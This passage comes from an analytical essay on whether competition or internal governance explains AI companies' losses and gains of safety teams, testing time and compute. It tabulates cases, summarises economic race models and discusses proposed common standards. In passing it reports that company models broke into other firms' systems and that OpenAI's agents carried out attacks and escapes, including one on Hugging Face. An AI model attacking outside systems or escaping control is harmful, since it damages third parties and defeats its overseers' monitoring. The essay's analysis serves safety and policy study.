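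If governance is to blame for the losses of safety staff and resources, companies with the same rivals should treat safety work very differently. The losses should also follow events inside a company, such as a boardroom fight or a change of leader, more closely than events in the market.

If closing a team is only a reorganisation, the same people should still be doing the same work with the same budget a year later. A company could show this with a staff list and its compute records.

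### The cases side by side

The last column is a judgement about how well the evidence supports the loss or gain itself, which is often clearer than the motive.

| Company | Date | Resource lost or gained | Reason given | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | Lost: both leaders of the Ethical AI team | A resignation, then a breach of security rules | Strong for the loss, disputed for the motive |
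| Meta | Sept 2022 | Lost: Responsible Innovation team | Most staff would move to other teams | Strong for the closure |
| Microsoft | Oct 2022–Mar 2023 | Lost: ethics and society team | Pressure to ship OpenAI's models, then general job cuts | Very strong: a recorded meeting |
| Google | Early 2023 | Lost: reviewers' authority over Bard | The launch was limited and experimental | Fairly strong: 18 employees and internal documents |
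| Google DeepMind | 2023–Aug 2024 | Gained: AGI safety team nearly doubled | None | Moderate: the team's own figures |
| OpenAI | July 2023–May 2024 | Lost: compute the Superalignment team expected, then the team | Closer integration with research | Fairly strong: several insiders, no records |
| Meta | Nov 2023 | Moved: Responsible AI team | Closer to product development | Strong for the move, weak for any loss |
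| OpenAI | May 2024 | Lost: time to test GPT-4o | Denied cutting corners | Strong: OpenAI did not dispute the single week |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | Lost: AGI Readiness team | Work would move to other teams | Strong for the closure, weak for what continued |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Lost: testing time, cut to days | Better automation | Moderate: eight anonymous testers |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | Loosened: safeguards may drop if a rival's are lower | A rival's conduct | Very strong: a published rule |
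| xAI | 2025–early 2026 | Lacking: two or three safety staff, later perhaps none | "Everyone's job is safety" | Moderate: anonymous sources |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Loosened: promise to pause | Competition and weak regulation | Very strong: a published rule |
| Anthropic | Apr–Nov 2026 | Gained: about 150 transferred staff, later more than 100; next model delayed | Security and alignment | Moderate: the company's account |
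| Meta | Apr–Sept 2026 | Gained: about five months for Muse | Security | Strong for the delay |
| OpenAI | July–Sept 2026 | Gained: training pauses, monitoring, staff time | Its agents' attacks and escapes | Moderate: the company's account |
| Google | Aug 2026 | Moved: risk team of about 90, due to leave DeepMind | Bringing safety teams together | Moderate: press reports |

The table is not a fair sample. Former staff and reporters publicise losses more readily than steady budgets, and six of the 17 rows concern OpenAI, whose former employees have spoken publicly the most. The table can still be used to check whether the cases fit a pattern, but not to estimate how common each kind of case is.

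### Two shared shocks

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 intensified competition for all the large developers, but three of the losses began earlier. Microsoft's first cut, in October 2022, still fits the competition explanation because its managers were already rushing to get OpenAI's models to customers. Google's dispute in 2020 and Meta's closure in September 2022 do not fit it well, at least if competition means a race between AI developers.

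After the launch, Google's reviewers lost influence over Bard, and OpenAI's testers later had a week or less to test new models. In the same period, DeepMind nearly doubled its AGI safety team. The losses most clearly linked to a rival's launch were therefore of time and authority, which a company can protect only if it is willing to delay products.

General cost-cutting could also have produced some of the losses in these years, such as the end of Microsoft's ethics and society team.

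The second shock came in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Both then spent more on safety and slowed some of their training. Competition had not eased, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and OpenAI was falling behind its revenue forecasts. This counts against the simplest form of the competition explanation, which predicts that neither company would slow down alone.

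A more careful version can account for the increases. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that care only about profit and can race, slow down or stop at any time. If the more advanced company gets too far ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and both hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, either outcome is stable, so the same two companies might race or slow down depending on what each expects the other to do.

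On this account, the summer's incidents could have changed the companies' behaviour by changing how likely a disaster seemed to them. That fits the timing at OpenAI but fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic's first large transfer of staff began in April, before it knew of the break-ins. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because a company can then build a lead before its rival can respond.

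Google's change of course over Bard resembles a race modelled in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). In the model, two companies can each launch a possibly unsafe product now, or test it first and launch later. The first to launch wins a larger share of the market. In some conditions, each company would wait if the other waited but hurry if the other launched, which the economists call a race driven by fear of missing out. Google likewise had the technology and held it back until OpenAI moved. In other conditions, the model shows the opposite problem, where companies wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rival's mistakes.

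### Rivals as a reason and as an excuse

Managers have openly cited competition. In February 2026, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

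Kaplan's argument is about safety as well as profit. A careful company that falls behind loses the advanced models it needs for its research and has less influence over how others behave. If he is right, keeping the old promise could have left the world less safe, even though Anthropic itself would have behaved better.

A sceptic can reply that companies cite rivals to excuse their own choices. Every AI company has a rival, so its executives can give this reason for any decision and shift responsibility to people outside the company. Executives who wanted a faster launch because of revenue, prestige or curiosity could say exactly what Kaplan said.

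The circumstances of a statement help distinguish reasons from excuses. John Montgomery's remarks about pressure at Microsoft were private, so they were not meant as a public excuse. OpenAI's rule on rivals' safeguards requires the company to confirm what the rival has done and announce any change, so it would be a cumbersome excuse. Anthropic's explanation deserves more suspicion because the company gave it in public and benefited from it.

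Anthropic's earlier policies offer some support for its sincerity. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic had always said in them that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so it had given this reason before it needed it. A commenter on the post objected that an unconditional promise is drastically different from a conditional one, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the promise itself. Both points are fair. If the exception was always there, competition is a more believable cause, but the promise was also weaker from the start than most readers thought.

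The post's writer had also been pushing for the change and took "significant responsibility" for it. Competition gave Anthropic a motive, but someone inside had to argue for the new policy and the company's leaders had to agree. Blaming competitive pressure alone didn't seem wrong to thezvi, but it did seem oversimplified.

Companies' later conduct is a better test than their statements. Semafor reported that, around the time of the change, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although no such regulation was in place.

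### What the economic models can and cannot settle

Much of the recent academic work supports the competition explanation. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more companies enter the race.

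As a simplified example, suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the companies' combined speed. Against one equal rival, speeding up by 10 percent raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. Against four equal rivals, the same increase raises its chance from 20 to 21.6 percent, a relative gain of about 8 percent. The extra speed is therefore more valuable relative to the company's original chance when it has more rivals.

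When enough companies are in the race, they keep going even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Jacob Coxon said he had found similar reasoning among his colleagues at Anthropic.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, the same period takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent figure comes from another group's worked example and is not an estimate of the real danger.

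Gan holds the companies' safety effort fixed at 5 percent of their compute, so his main results concern speed and not safety budgets. He does report that requiring every company to raise its safety share to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, a much smaller drop than when they all slow down. In this model, time is the scarcest safety resource, and it is also what companies in the table seem to have lost most directly to competition.

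However, Gan's method can't separate competition from governance. He assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, then works out what could make them go so fast. He attributes a small part of that speed to impatience and to each company bearing only part of the shared risk, and the rest to the contest for commercial leadership. Overconfident leaders or a culture that prizes speed would also speed companies up, but their effect would be counted as competition. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the speed by itself.

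Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gets a different result by studying ordinary errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In his model, several businesses buy access to one AI model and compete for the same customers. A business whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can take customers from the others, so competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer of the underlying model may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

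Tsoy's result supports Mark Zuckerberg's argument, made after the delay of Muse, that a company has commercial reasons to make an agent trustworthy. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and includes only one developer, so his model doesn't cover a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. The model helps explain why a company might pay for reliability and monitoring while neglecting alignment research on future systems.

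The models give different results mainly because they cover different kinds of harm and different rewards for being first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes from this kind of work that competition does not always reduce safety and that its effects have to be established in each setting.

### Companies with the same rivals

Competition alone cannot explain why xAI's safety team had two or three people in 2025, while DeepMind's had at least 30 in 2024. It also cannot explain why Anthropic gave METR access much like an employee's in October 2026, while OpenAI agreed a month later to a review of a single training run. In both comparisons, the companies were competing in the same market at nearly the same time.

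A defender of the competition explanation could answer that companies in the same market may still face different levels of pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that "competition is driving a race to the bottom" and that the need to survive makes the race worse, since many AI companies are start-ups that lose money quickly. A company that may run out of cash next year has little reason to worry about a disaster ten years away.

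Survival does not appear to have been the main influence. If it were, start-ups should have neglected safety much more than rich companies. xAI fits this prediction, but Microsoft, Google and Meta could all have afforded their ethics teams. Anthropic promised to pause when it was much smaller and depended on investors, and it narrowed the promise in the year it became one of the largest AI businesses.

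Internal events also explain the timing of several losses better than any rival's launch does. OpenAI's refusals to provide compute hurt the Superalignment team more after the team lost Ilya Sutskever's support in the board crisis of November 2023. The company closed that team and the AGI Readiness team as their leaders left. Google prepared to move its risk team in the same month that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of DeepMind.

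Yet companies with very different governance have also behaved alike. OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a major model in 2025 without a safety report. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to monitor hacking tests in 2026, and the AI Safety Index found that four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. These similarities are some of the best evidence for competition as a cause, although a shared culture could also produce them. All of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, researchers move between the companies, and David Robinson blamed habits common to Silicon Valley when he left OpenAI in October 2026.

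Unlike the history of these companies, an experiment can hold competition constant. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a game in pairs. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

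Every pair played the same race, but players behaved differently. Those who began with an Unsafe choice tended to make more Unsafe choices later. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the other player had just made one. Falling behind also tended to make Unsafe choices more likely.

These findings fit a mixture of competition and the players' own inclinations, but they are tentative. The researchers had planned to test whether the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk affected their choices. They found no support for either idea and looked for the other patterns afterwards. The players were also individuals risking only their own winnings, whereas a company has a board, staff who may object and the power to harm people outside the race.

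### What survived the reorganisations

Staff often stayed with the company when it closed or split up a safety team, as at Meta in November 2023 and Google in 2024. The reorganisation explanation fits what happened to staff fairly well in these cases. It fits less well at OpenAI, where about half of Rosie Campbell's team left the company when AGI Readiness closed.

The explanation accounts less well for what happened to the work itself, since staff who move to a different job may stop reviewing launches or advising the board. OpenAI has since closed even the team that was due to take over some of the readiness projects. Nobody outside these companies can test the prediction about budgets, because none of the companies has published a team's budget before and after it moved.

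In May 2024, Salib considered a related defence of OpenAI, that it might just have been downsizing a division it no longer needed. He found this implausible because Sutskever and Jan Leike could easily have moved to equally well-paid work on making models more capable, so they had no need to hold on to an obsolete team. He concluded that OpenAI had either abandoned public safety in favour of profit or had never meant its warnings.

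His argument works against the idea that the team had become unnecessary, but he left out the possibility that OpenAI still valued the work and organised it differently. John Schulman later praised OpenAI's support for alignment research, which fits that possibility. The team's compute shortage is a stronger reply to OpenAI because it began before the reorganisation.

### Altman and Brockman's case for common standards

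Altman and Brockman gave their own version of the competition explanation in an essay on OpenAI's website on 30 November 2026. They complained that OpenAI had to make safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, and cited the September pause, which they said came "at a real competitive cost".

They do not want less competition. In their view, it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They want developers to keep competing commercially while sharing safety standards, so that a company which takes more care is not at a disadvantage. They propose two principles:

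- limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve;
- proof of sufficient safeguards before a developer goes beyond each of a series of capability thresholds.

The first threshold would depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached that threshold. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

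Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The essay also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, although a standard can protect a careful company from its rivals only if those rivals have to follow it too.

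A company might sincerely want such rules. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In Gan's model, when one company alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit comes from binding every company.

OpenAI's record partly supports the sceptic, however. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that companies might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, and said that individual companies should be held "to an extremely high standard of acting responsibly". A year later OpenAI opposed a Californian bill that would have bound its large rivals as well. It may have objected to the bill's details and still wanted common rules, but it passed up one chance to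 get them.

The September pause also complicates the essay's argument. It shows that caution can set a company back, but OpenAI chose to pause without a common standard, after its agents had caused serious incidents. The July attack on Hugging Face is even harder to blame on unequal standards, because OpenAI had not done monitoring of its agents that its own researchers considered important. Common rules can stop rivals from gaining an advantage through carelessness, but they don't make a company listen to its own staff about safety.

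### Pressure, and how much of it reaches safety work

The competition and governance explanations are compatible if competition creates the pressure and governance determines how much of it reaches safety work. Suppose rivalry gives two companies the same reason to launch ten weeks early. At one, an independent committee allows the launch to move up by only two weeks, and testers lose that much time. At the other, the chief executive sets the date and testers lose nine weeks.

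This combined view explains more of the table than either part alone. It is consistent with several companies weakening their promises under pressure while xAI and DeepMind staff their safety teams very differently. It is also consistent with the increases of 2026, when leaders and boards accepted delays despite facing strong rivals.

The Google dispute of 2020 arose before any rival's chatbot threatened the company, so a race between developers cannot explain every case. Pressure on safety staff can come from any valuable product, and a race adds to it.

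Competition and governance are also not independent causes, because competition can weaken the governance meant to limit its effects. Microsoft's investment gave it a veto over part of OpenAI's charter in 2019, and the chance to move to Microsoft helped staff defeat the board in 2023.

An explanation with two causes risks fitting any outcome. A researcher can always call governance weak at companies that cut safety work and strong at those that did not. To avoid this, the researcher would have to rate each company's governance before looking at the outcome, using facts such as who can stop a launch, who appoints those people and whether they have their own staff.

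Two findings would refute the combined view. If, under similar pressure, companies where an independent body can stop a launch lost as much testing time and compute as companies without one, governance would not be determining how much that pressure affects safety work. If a binding rule slowed every developer equally and they still rushed their tests and left systems unmonitored, competition would not have been the source of the pressure. Nobody has run either test, and the second needs a law or agreement that does not yet exist.

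Current evidence supports the combined view only moderately. Competition seems to matter most for launch dates and promises to stop. Governance seems to matter most for the size of safety teams, outside access, and whether staff get the compute they were promised. Some staff moves were reorganisations, though nobody has shown that the work and the budget survived intact.

### Safeguards that fail together

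The cause also affects how people should estimate risk. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, wrote that "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". Competition can weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose a company relies on a pre-release test and a monitor. Each fails 10 percent of the time under weak competition and 50 percent under strong competition, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each safeguard then fails 30 percent of the time overall. Someone who treats the failures as independent will expect both to fail 9 percent of the time (30 percent of 30 percent). But both fail 1 percent of the time under weak competition (10 percent of 10 percent) and 25 percent under strong competition, which averages 13 percent. The same arithmetic applies to safeguards at two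 companies if competition weakens both. If the failures come from each company's own leaders instead, a second company's safeguards offer more independent protection, although two safeguards inside one badly run company may still fail together.
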